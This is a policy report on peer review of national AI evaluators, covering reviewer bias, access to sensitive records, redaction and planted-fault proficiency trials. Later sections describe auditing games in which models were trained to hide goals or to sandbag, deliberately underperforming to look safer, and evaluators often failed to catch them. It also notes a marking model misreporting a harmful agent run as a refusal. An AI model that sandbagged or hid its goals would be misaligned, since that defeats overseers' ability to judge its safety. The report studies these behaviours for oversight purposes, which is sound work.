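Reviewer 2 is the most generous, at 6 points above the overall average of 63, but is equally generous to everybody. The programme can correct for that by subtracting 6 points from each of this reviewer's scores. Reviewer 4's average is only 2 points too high, which looks harmless. To see whether a reviewer has favoured a particular regime, the programme can calculate

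expected score = reviewer's average + regime's average − overall average.

For Reviewer 4 and Regime C, this gives an expected score of 65 + 55 − 63 = 57. The actual score was 66, 9 points higher. None of the other 15 scores is more than 3 points from its expected value. The true favour is probably larger than 9 points, because Reviewer 4's generous score raised both averages used in the calculation. Reviewers 1 and 4 agree exactly on the other three regimes but differ by 16 points on Regime C. The favour could also change the result. If the passing minimum were 54, Regime C would pass with its average of 55, but without Reviewer 4 its average would be about 51.

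A gap like this justifies asking questions but doesn't prove favouritism. Reviewer 4 may have noticed something in Regime C that the others missed. Real scores also vary by chance. If each one typically strayed by 5 points at random, a table of this size would contain a gap of 9 points or more about one time in five, even if all the reviewers were honest. The programme should look for a pattern over several rounds, such as a reviewer who is repeatedly generous to military allies or to regimes that test a former employer's models.

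None of this works with reviewers who serve only once. If Reviewer 4 had scored only Regime C, the programme could not tell whether that reviewer was generous to everyone or only to Regime C. Reviewers should commit to at least three or four reviews, and the organisers should mix the teams so that the same people do not always work together. Because there are so few national evaluators, it might take several years to collect enough scores. In the meantime, reviewers could all score the same few anonymised case files before they join a team. This would show who is generous in general, but not who would favour a friend.

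## Giving reviewers access to sensitive material

Even an impartial review team can judge only what the host lets it see. Much of the best evidence about an AI regime could help somebody build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards, so a sensible host will hesitate to share it. Inspectors of nuclear sites, airports, secure computer chips and chemical plants already work under rules about who may see sensitive material, where they may see it, and how much they may report. An AI programme could borrow much from these rules, although some of them protect the host so well that other countries learn almost nothing.

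### Nuclear security missions

Besides holding safety reviews like the one in Japan, the IAEA sends teams to assess how well a state protects its nuclear material from theft and sabotage. This programme, the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), began in 1995. It had carried out 100 missions in 60 countries by September 2023, according to the IAEA booklet of the same name.

Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the host government controls nearly every part of a review mission. It requests the mission, agrees the scope, confirms the team and decides which sensitive information to show. The team spends about two weeks in the country. Its members sign a confidentiality undertaking, look after their notes according to the host's security rules, and destroy or return any sensitive material at the end. The host receives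 one copy of the report and the IAEA keeps another for its own staff. Nobody else can read any of it unless the host agrees.

The public gets a press release. After a mission to Zimbabwe, for example, NEI Magazine could list the countries that the seven team members came from and the ministries they had talked to, but this would not help a neighbouring country decide whether Zimbabwe's radioactive material was secure. Governments get slightly more. With the host's permission, the IAEA adds good practices to a database of over 500 entries, which only each state's designated contacts can open. The IAEA has published 100 of these practices after removing sensitive details about the hosts. One is to promptly disable the passes of staff on sick leave. The database includes only good practices, so readers cannot use it to learn from other states' mistakes.

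Secrecy also limits what the team itself can find out. According to the guidelines, reviewers may lack the time or access to judge whether a site's protection would work, since that depends on secrets such as how long the barriers would delay an intruder. The reviewers instead examine how the state tests its own protection.

An AI programme could adopt the rules on notes almost unchanged. But if other states want to know whether they can rely on the host's tests, the host can't choose all the evidence and decide whether anyone reads the report.

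### Aviation security audits

ICAO publishes each country's safety scores on its website. In 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it began to audit how well states protect aircraft from hijackers and bombers, and it discloses much less about those audits.

Before an audit, the state signs an agreement with ICAO. Auditors, many of them on loan from other governments, then read the state's rules and usually visit an airport to watch staff screen passengers and guard aircraft. Their evidence stays confidential. ICAO writes the report and sends it to the audited state, which must reply with a plan to fix the problems. Other governments can log in to a restricted website to see how far the state has implemented each critical element of security oversight. The site also shows any "significant security concern", ICAO's term for a failing that puts international flights at immediate risk.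 Other governments see the full report only if the audited state shares it, which ICAO encourages. The public sees little beyond global and regional averages.

ICAO has a good reason to treat safety and security audits differently. Aircraft are no more likely to crash because the public learns that a country inspects them badly, but revealing that an airport never searches its cleaners might show someone how to get a bomb on board.

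Only some of an AI regime's weaknesses are dangerous to disclose. Terrorists gain nothing from learning that AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, but they could gain a lot from learning that an institute has no test for a certain class of pathogen, or that nobody watches its network at weekends. A single publication rule for the whole report would either expose the dangerous weaknesses or needlessly hide the others.

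### Peer assessment of IT certifiers

Governments also certify the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The evidence for this, which includes companies' designs and the methods testers used to attack the products, is more like the evidence in AI safety. More than 30 countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which they accept each other's certificates up to an agreed level of scrutiny. In the countries that issue certificates, a certification body checks the work of testing laboratories, and experts from other members periodically assess that body. A new certification body has to let these experts shadow it while it certifies real products.

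The assessors read the laboratories' technical reports, usually at the certification body's offices, and must keep them confidential. National secrecy law and the manufacturers' nondisclosure terms largely determine whether they can take anything away. The assessors report to a committee of the member countries. The public can see which certification bodies the members recognise and can read a short report on each certified product, but not the laboratory's full account of how it tried to break into the product.

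The EU's newer scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is more open. Bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. The body provides a list of products it has certified, and the visiting experts examine the evaluations of at least two of them in detail. A group of national cybersecurity authorities gives an opinion on the experts' report, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes it.

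Following two evaluations from start to finish is a good way for experts to find out whether a certifier can tell careful laboratory work from careless work, without repeating the tests. The weakness is that the certification body lists the evaluations on offer, and it will naturally offer work it is proud of.

### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for inspecting a place whose owner wants to hide part of it. Any member can ask the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out a "challenge inspection" in another member state. That state has no right to refuse, but it can insist on managed access, which means shielding some items while still answering the inspectors' question.

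The convention lets the host remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site. The host can also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The host's staff take any photographs the inspectors want. The host can limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a substance on the convention's lists, so that the inspectors learn nothing else about what the plant makes. The OPCW's instruments have a setting for this, which compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches.

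A host that blocks access to something must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' question another way. It can ask the OPCW to leave confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons out of the final report, but the OPCW's staff decide. The report goes to the member states, not the public. The inspectors must state in it how much access they had and whether that was enough to do their job.

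Nobody has tested these rules in a real dispute, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has practised them in exercises, and hosts use similar measures during its routine visits to chemical plants.

### An access plan for AI

An AI programme could take its rules for the visit mainly from the chemical convention and its rules for the report mainly from aviation security. For an evaluator's main records, the result might look like this:

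| Record | How reviewers see it | What they can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions on hacking | Random sample, on site | Judgements of quality |
| Test questions on weapons | Summary for the team; small sample for a cleared specialist, on site | How the evaluator wrote and checked them |
| Raw transcripts | Random sample, on site; hazardous answers withheld | Counts of errors |
| Model access terms | Key clauses whole, on site; technical annexes withheld | Notes on the clauses |
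| Staffing | Whole, without names | A copy |
| Decision memos | A few cases, on site, with intelligence withheld | Dates, offices and decisions |

Reviewers mostly see sensitive material on site because copies are hard to protect. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has worked inside several developers, is an obvious target for thieves. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. If reviewers took files home to five countries, the files would need protection on five networks.

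Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also preferred on-site work for outsiders who test models, but considered it unfeasible at the time. Peer reviewers, however, mostly read files, for which they need little more than a locked room and a computer with no network connection.

Sampling works well for test questions. If a share *p* of the questions is faulty, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* questions includes at least one faulty one is about

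1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose an evaluator has 600 hacking questions and 60 are faulty. A sample of 30 would include at least one faulty question about 96 per cent of the time. If only 12 were faulty, it would include one a little under half the time. Missing such rare faults is acceptable because the reviewers want to know whether the evaluator is generally careless and do not need to find every mistake.

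The reviewers have to draw the sample themselves. If the evaluator supplies a shortlist, as a certification body does under EUCC, it can leave out its worst work and the formula no longer applies. The evaluator could number all the questions, and the reviewers could then pick the sample by rolling dice in front of its staff. The host should be able to replace a question that is too dangerous to show, but the reviewers should count the replacements. One or two in 30 would be understandable, while ten would suggest that the host was hiding something.

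Questions about weapons need more care because their answer keys are so dangerous. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked such questions, perhaps with made-up examples, instead of showing them. Most of the review team should see only this description. A specialist with the right security clearance could then read a few of the real questions and tell the others whether they are sound. Because the team would be relying heavily on one person's opinion, a programme that can find two such specialists should send both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for audits of AI companies, in which only part of the team sees certain material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

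A test of an AI agent can produce thousands of pages of transcript. Reviewers could pick a few runs and check whether the recorded score matches what the model did. For hazardous runs, a program could work like the OPCW's instruments and report only a number, such as how many runs the evaluator counted as the model's failure when a software error had ended them. Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI model summarise material too sensitive to show directly. A summary can leave out the important part, by accident or because of how the host worded the request. The reviewers should therefore write the instructions themselves, and someone with clearance should compare a few summaries with the originals. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs may eventually let reviewers check some facts about records without seeing them.

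Reviewers should see in full the clauses on timing, publication and termination in a national evaluator's agreements with developers, because these show who can silence the evaluator. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared developers' terms for outside testers and found large differences. OpenAI let testers publish without its approval only if they had run the tests independently on a released model. It required approval for anything about pre-release tests, and had the final say on which excerpts went into its own launch documents. Google DeepMind did not name its outside testers and wrote the reports on their findings itself. Developers disclosed much of this in answer to a survey, so a national evaluator can hardly claim that the equivalent clauses in its own agreements are trade secrets.

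Staffing records are the easiest to share. Reviewers can take a table of posts, specialities, vacancies and previous employers off site if it omits names, and most evaluators could publish it. An intelligence agency such as the NSA may refuse to reveal exact numbers but could give ranges.

Decision memos fall in between, because the host may need to redact intelligence about attackers. If a redacted passage seems to explain why a minister overruled the testers, a reviewer with clearance should read it and tell the rest of the team whether it supports the decision.

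### The case for publishing more, and for publishing less

The Canadian institute's paper, published by ISED, argues that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency", with exceptions for dangerous material and some test questions. It also says evaluators should disclose the limits of their results and any conflicts of interest. The paper is about evaluations of models, but much of its reasoning applies to reviews of the regimes that run those evaluations.

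Publishing more lets other evaluators find mistakes and repeat the work, and it lets foreign governments judge whether a result applies to them. It also makes it harder to conceal poor work by claiming secrecy. Publicity may also change behaviour, as the OECD's reviews of foreign bribery suggest.

A leak, however, is irreversible. Publishing even part of a test set can ruin the rest. The Canadian institute points out that a developer can use released questions to generate similar ones and train on those, so an evaluator has to withhold a large proportion, and nobody has settled how large. Confidentiality can also make people more candid. Petteri Tiippana, who heads Finland's nuclear safety authority, called confidential exchange with visiting experts one of the main benefits of the IAEA's security missions. Evaluators also need to keep some information from developers, who might otherwise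 prepare their models for the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides.

Most of these arguments for secrecy concern the contents of tests, unfixed weaknesses, and what staff tell reviewers in confidence. They hardly apply to ratings, dates, outlines of methods, or a government's reply to its reviewers, all of which should normally be public.

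Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the international network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The case-by-case decisions will cause most of the arguments, so a review programme needs a default for them. Anyone who wants to keep something secret should have to name the kind of sensitive detail involved and who a leak would harm.

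### A report in three layers

The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences for an evaluation: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. A peer review could similarly produce separate versions of its report for the public, trusted bodies and the reviewed state.

The public version would contain the dates, the makeup of the team, the ratings for each criterion, the main findings in plain language, the number of reviewers who disagreed and the government's reply. Participating states would also get the reasons for each rating and a description of any weakness serious enough to affect whether they should rely on the regime. Only the reviewed state would get the details it needs to fix weaknesses.

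Suppose the evaluator's staff take five hours to notice a harmless program trying to get out during a containment drill. The public would learn that the regime is below the minimum for containment in practice. Other states would learn that detection took five hours and would be advised not to send the evaluator unreleased models until it passes a second drill. Only the reviewed state would learn which connection its monitoring had missed.

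Even the public sentence might attract an attacker. The reviewers could withhold it for up to 90 days while the evaluator makes repairs, as security researchers often do when they find a flaw in a company's software. After 90 days they would publish it even if the repairs were unfinished.

The version for participating states will probably leak eventually. If, for illustration, each of nine other governments had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. That version should therefore contain nothing that would help anybody build a weapon or break into a network, even if all its intended readers have security clearance.

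Reviewers and the reviewed state will also disagree about which version a passage belongs in. Under the nuclear security rules, the reviewed state would win every such dispute. The chemical convention's approach is better, so the state should mark the passages it wants to restrict and give a reason for each, and the reviewers should decide within a month. A state that still objects could go to the same small panel that hears appeals about ratings. The ratings must be identical in all three versions, or a government could accept a severe rating in private and advertise a milder one.

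### Developers' secrets

A national evaluator holds many company secrets, which the companies may not want foreign officials to see. This concern has already come up in Europe. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*, reported that a network of evaluators had reviewed outside assessments of AI models at a European Commission workshop. The Commission planned to use the results in its rules for evaluations under the AI Act. Bertuzzi noted that such reviews might intensify AI companies' concerns about confidentiality.

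The workshop dealt with individual evaluations rather than whole regimes, but a developer would have much the same complaint about a review of either. The developer agreed to show its model to one institute under a contract, and people from several other institutes, who never signed that contract, want to read the results. Some of them may come from a country with a rival developer. If the regime is voluntary, the developer can respond by giving the evaluator less access next time.

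The complaint is reasonable where reviewers would learn how a model works, but for the most part they don't need to. To judge whether an institute tests well, reviewers need to see what its staff tried, when they stopped and what they concluded. The host can redact the developer's technical information before the visit.

Future access agreements should allow peer reviewers to see specified records on site. Developers would then know the terms in advance and could object to a particular reviewer or document, but could not block the review. The EU and the United States had to make a comparable arrangement before their medicine regulators could exchange full inspection reports containing companies' trade secrets.

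### What readers lost in METR's assessment of Anthropic

An assessment that METR published in November 2026 shows how much can be lost to redaction, even when reviewers have excellent access. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

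METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and the report discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

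Readers can still examine the public part of the argument. Benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. That range runs from almost no change to an alarming increase. METR's staff could weigh these figures against what they had seen inside the company, but readers had to trust the staff's judgement. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more harmful, since outside experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

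A summary can mislead even if every word is defensible. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the figure was so close to two.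 Peer reviewers should therefore write the public summary themselves and not leave it to the reviewed state.

Anthropic defends redaction on the grounds that evaluators would otherwise get less access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets outside evaluators study the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. This argument is fair, because METR would have learned less if Anthropic had expected everything it shared to be published.

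But there was no level of access between METR's and the public's. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is no reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic may worry that a committee would leak, but it would have been easier to settle who could read what before METR started work. A foreign minister deciding whether to rely on another state's tests would be in much the same position as Byrne, so the terms of reference for a peer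 review should specify who can read what.

### A rule for withheld material

METR regularly tells readers how much redaction matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR saw a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that are missing from the public version. Without such statements, readers could not tell whether redaction had made a few harmless cuts or removed most of the evidence.

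AI peer reviews should require reviewers to state, for every important item that was withheld, what it was, why it is missing and whether it would change the conclusion. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary of the context that readers of an AI audit need, and these statements could go in that summary.

Reviewers who have seen material withheld from their readers can answer the last question directly. They might write that the public report omits 40 questions about biological weapons because the answers are hazardous, and that a reader who saw them would have no reason to change the rating. Reviewers who have not seen the material either should consider whether anything it might plausibly contain could move the rating across the minimum. If so, they should record the rating as "not established", and other states should not rely on that part of the regime. ICAO treats missing evidence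 just as strictly in its safety audits.

This will sometimes be unfair. The NSA may have excellent benchmarks that it cannot show to any foreigner, and the American regime would get no credit for them. But an ally with no evidence about those benchmarks would be unwise to depend on them. The United States could still look for another way to answer the reviewers' question, as hosts that block access are expected to do under the chemical convention.

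When even a description would give away the secret, the reviewers could publish just how many items they withheld, what kind of sensitive detail these contained and how they affected the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, and a captured team could declare every redaction harmless. The programme could guard against this by picking a few redactions at random after each review and asking a cleared expert from outside the team to read the originals. If the expert thinks one of them would have changed a rating, the programme should correct the public report and check the remaining redactions.

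## Testing a national evaluator with planted faults

An evaluator can show foreign reviewers that its tests work without revealing the tests. Reviewers can give it problems whose answers they already know and count how many it gets right. Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water routinely take proficiency tests of this kind. The most useful example for AI comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), because its laboratories belong to governments that often distrust each other.

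### How the OPCW tests chemical laboratories

The OPCW can send soil or other samples from a suspected chemical weapons attack to laboratories it has "designated" for the work. A laboratory earns and keeps that status by finding chemicals that another laboratory has added to test samples.

In each test, one laboratory prepares the samples and another marks the answers. The preparers usually add four to nine chemicals linked to weapons (Konopski, Liu and colleagues, 2014, *OPCW Proficiency Test*). The concentrations range from 1 to 50 parts per million, and the preparers often add something like diesel fuel to make the chemicals harder to find (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026, *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*). Participants also receive blank samples of the same soil or water, without the added chemicals, so they can notice contamination. They have 15 days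 to identify the chemicals, each by at least two different techniques.

Under the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), staff replaced each laboratory's name with a code so that markers wouldn't know whose answers they were reading. Participants had to write in English so that their language wouldn't reveal who they were. A laboratory gets an A if it identifies every chemical, a B if it misses one, a C if it finds more than it misses, and a D if it finds fewer than half. Reporting a chemical that isn't there earns an F, however good the other answers are. In a real case, that mistake could lead to a false accusation against a country.

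The tests are hard, and only 7 of 24 regular participants got an A in the round reported in March 2025 (OPCW, 2025). A year later, 12 of 25 got an A, 8 a B, 3 a C and 2 a D (OPCW, 2026). For that round, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one marked the answers. China, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each had at least one laboratory with an A. The OPCW publishes the grades by laboratory name, along with the chemicals each laboratory missed. Hungary's laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it had not supplied enough data to support any of them.

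A laboratory must do well in repeated tests before the OPCW designates it. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), it needs accreditation, must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests, and must have scored three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. Once designated, it must take a test at least once a year, with few exceptions. If it does badly, the OPCW suspends it or withdraws its designation, and stops sending it real samples. In March 2026, 4 of the 29 designated laboratories were under suspension, compared with 1 of 30 in August 2024, according to the OPCW's 2024 document of the same title.

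The tests can also expose faults in tools that many laboratories share. In a 2023 test, Koester and her colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used a standard database that matched one unknown chemical to the wrong compound, with a stated probability of 85 per cent. They discovered that the database entry was wrong when they made a sample of that compound and it did not match the unknown chemical. They write that they would have failed the test and lost their designation if they had trusted the entry. Comparing laboratories with each other might never have revealed this error, because they could all have used the same database and agreed on the wrong answer.

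### The Network's joint tests

National AI evaluators have tested models together, but nobody knew the right answers in advance. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint exercises by the International Network of institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Larger exercises followed in February and July 2025, and the United States did not take part in the July exercise. The paper found no later exercise.

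The February exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe how Singapore's institute put the same harmful and harmless requests to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes had newly translated over 6,000 of these requests. Safeguards in other languages came within about 10 to 15 per cent of those in English, and were weakest against attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computer set-ups.

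In July the institutes moved on to testing AI agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, they gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that one model behaved acceptably in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14 to 35 per cent. Two other models also marked the results and disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, usually because the models were too lenient. In one case, a marking model wrote that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded the response as an outright refusal.

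These exercises helped the institutes improve a shared method, as intended, but they are much weaker evidence of how good any one institute is. Singapore ran most of the language, fraud and privacy tests, and the others mainly translated the tasks and judged the answers. When human markers disagreed about whether an agent had done harm, there was no answer key to show who was right. The samples were also small, so a difference of two percentage points between languages amounted to about three tasks.

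In the summer of 2025, the developers Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test for invented facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

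Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests on the other's models, and a trial of national evaluators could work the same way. But neither company knew beforehand what the other should find. If Anthropic had missed a serious flaw in o3 that OpenAI didn't know about either, the exercise would have looked just as successful.

### Searching for a flaw that somebody planted

Auditing games solve this problem. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team, which does not know what the first one did, tries to find it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden goal in the same model. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data found the goal, but the fourth, which had only the access a customer would have, did not.

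In December, the UK's AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI ran a harder game to find out whether testers could spot "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its true ability and so looks safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two flawed and three clean. The team had to prove that each flawed model could do at least 10 percentage points better on some task than it normally did. The team could also give the models odd but harmless habits, to catch testers who treated anything strange as suspicious.

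The three or four searchers spent up to 160 hours in total on the first phase. They caught one flawed model, missed the other and raised false alarms about all three clean ones, so they judged only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, which often brings out hidden abilities. They found the flawed model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

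This result is sobering because the searchers came from organisations that specialise in testing models. But it covers only one team and a handful of models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate a general detection rate from it. The preparers were also trying hard to win. In an easier practice game, where they made only a token effort, simple methods mostly worked, although the searchers still missed one flawed model.

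False alarms matter as much as misses. If the organisers had counted only how many flawed models the searchers caught, the searchers could have won by flagging all five models.

### A planted-fault trial, step by step

A planted-fault trial would turn these games into a regular test of national evaluators. As in the OPCW's tests, the organisers would ask one institute to prepare the models and another to mark the answers, and neither would compete in that round. The OPCW gives an A to laboratories that prepare or mark a test properly, which is a sensible way to persuade busy institutes to take a turn.

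The preparers would start from models that anybody can download, so no developer would have to give up a trade secret. They would train flaws into some models and only harmless quirks into the others. The flaws could include sandbagging, leaking private data, or slipping errors into computer code. To test whether an evaluator can extract weapons information, the preparers should use a harmless substitute, such as the recipe for an invented substance that the model is not supposed to reveal. An evaluator that can extract this recipe has shown some of the skill needed to extract a real one.

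Before sending anything out, the preparers would confirm that each flaw appears reliably and that the clean models do not have it. The markers would check this independently, and both groups would sign a sealed answer key. Without these checks, an evaluator could lose marks for missing a flaw that wasn't there.

The evaluator would then receive copies of the models under code names, without learning how many were flawed. It would run them on its own computers, because if the organisers hosted the models, they could record every question it asked and learn the tests the trial was meant to protect.

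The evaluator's testers should have the same type of access they get to real models. If they normally work through a customer's connection, they could start with that, while the institute's computing staff keep the model's internals out of reach. They could then repeat the trial with full access. If they caught four in ten planted flaws with customer access and nine in ten with full access, the reviewers would learn that the regime needs better access more than better testers.

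After a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, the evaluator would report only whether each model had a flaw, what type it was, and how confident it was in that verdict. The OPCW also requires laboratories to submit the data behind each answer, but an AI evaluator's supporting data would be the transcripts and methods it wants to hide.

Without that evidence, a guess is more likely to be right. A chemist has almost no chance of guessing the right compound because there are so many possibilities, but an evaluator who can answer only "flawed" or "clean" will guess right half the time if the two are equally common. Asking for the type of flaw makes a lucky guess much less likely. If there are ten equally likely types, an evaluator who guesses the type for a flawed model will be right one time in ten.

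For each evaluator, the markers would publish the share of flawed models it missed and the share of clean models it wrongly flagged. As an invented example, suppose that 5 in 100 real models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of clean models. It would flag about 14 in every 100 models, only 4 or 5 of them correctly, and ministers would soon start ignoring its warnings. The evaluator would see its own mistakes in detail and, as in the OPCW's tests, would have to explain their causes before it could enter the next round. The types of flaw it missed, like other gaps in its testing, should stay confidential unless it agrees to share them.

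### How many models a trial needs

A perfect score in a small trial is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that an evaluator misses a share *u* of all flaws like those in the trial. If the flaws are independent of each other, its chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *u*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *u* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − ⁿ√0.05.

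If an evaluator catches the flaws in all ten flawed models, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 26 per cent. An evaluator that misses a quarter of such flaws would still get a perfect score in about one trial out of 20. For a large number of flawed models, *n*, the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*.

| Flawed models, with none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
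|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same formula applies to false alarms on clean models, so an evaluator would have to judge 58 models without a mistake to show that both rates are below 10 per cent. The searchers in the sandbagging game had 240 hours for five models, or 48 hours for each. At that pace, 58 models would take almost 2,800 hours, which is about a year and a half of work for one person. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute expected automated tests of one model to take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and its most thorough tests to take several weeks. An institute could not spend that long on each of 58 trial models every year and still test real ones.

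Demanding a perfect score would also fail many good evaluators. An evaluator that misses 1 flaw in 20 has a 60 per cent chance of catching all the flaws in a trial of 10, but a 23 per cent chance in a trial of 29. If the organisers allow one miss, they need 46 flawed models to show that the miss rate is below 10 per cent. The OPCW also allows an occasional mistake, since a laboratory can keep its designation with a single B.

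Smaller trials are better at exposing weak evaluators than at certifying strong ones. An evaluator that misses 10 per cent of flaws on average has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing four or more out of ten, so luck would be an unlikely explanation for such a result. An evaluator that misses 40 per cent has well under a 1 per cent chance of finding all ten. A trial with ten flawed and ten clean models could distinguish a competent institute from a very poor one, and would take roughly 960 hours at the pace of the sandbagging game.

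The organisers could run a trial of that size each year and add up the results. An evaluator with no misses in three rounds would have caught 30 flaws, which brings the upper bound below 10 per cent. This works only if the evaluator's skill stays about the same, and a small institute can lose much of its skill when two people leave. The flaws also have to be different, because a method that catches a flaw in one model will probably catch the same flaw in the others, so ten models with the same flaw are more like one test than ten.

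Even a yearly trial will take staff away from other work. The OPCW has acknowledged that its compulsory tests are a significant burden on laboratories that also analyse real samples, and it sometimes gives a laboratory an A without a test. An AI programme should be more reluctant to waive a trial for an evaluator that has been testing real models, because nobody can mark that work without knowing what flaws the models had.

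### Planted flaws and natural ones

An evaluator might be good at finding flaws that other institutes plant but bad at finding those that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues admit that their flawed models may differ from models with naturally occurring flaws. A flaw hidden on purpose may be harder to find than an accidental one, and the model's written reasoning may show no trace of it. But a planted flaw may also be easier to remove by further training than one that arose on its own.

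A good score on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. An evaluator that misses fewer than 10 per cent of the flaws in a trial has shown that rate only for flaws of that kind. A bad score is more informative, since there is little reason to trust an institute with natural flaws if it can't find a range of planted ones. The organisers can narrow the gap between planted and natural flaws by having several teams prepare the test models with different methods. They could also ask developers for old, unreleased versions of models with accidental flaws that the developers found later. Such versions would be scarce, but even two or three in a round would show whether evaluators do much worse on them.

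### Evaluators on their best behaviour

An institute that knows it is being tested may assign its best people and let them work through the weekend. Its score will then reflect its best work, which may be well above the standard of its routine work.

Under the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998), a laboratory could lose its designation for mistakes on control samples, whose contents the OPCW knew, as well as for mistakes in proficiency tests. If a laboratory cannot tell which sample is the control, it has to take equal care with all of them.

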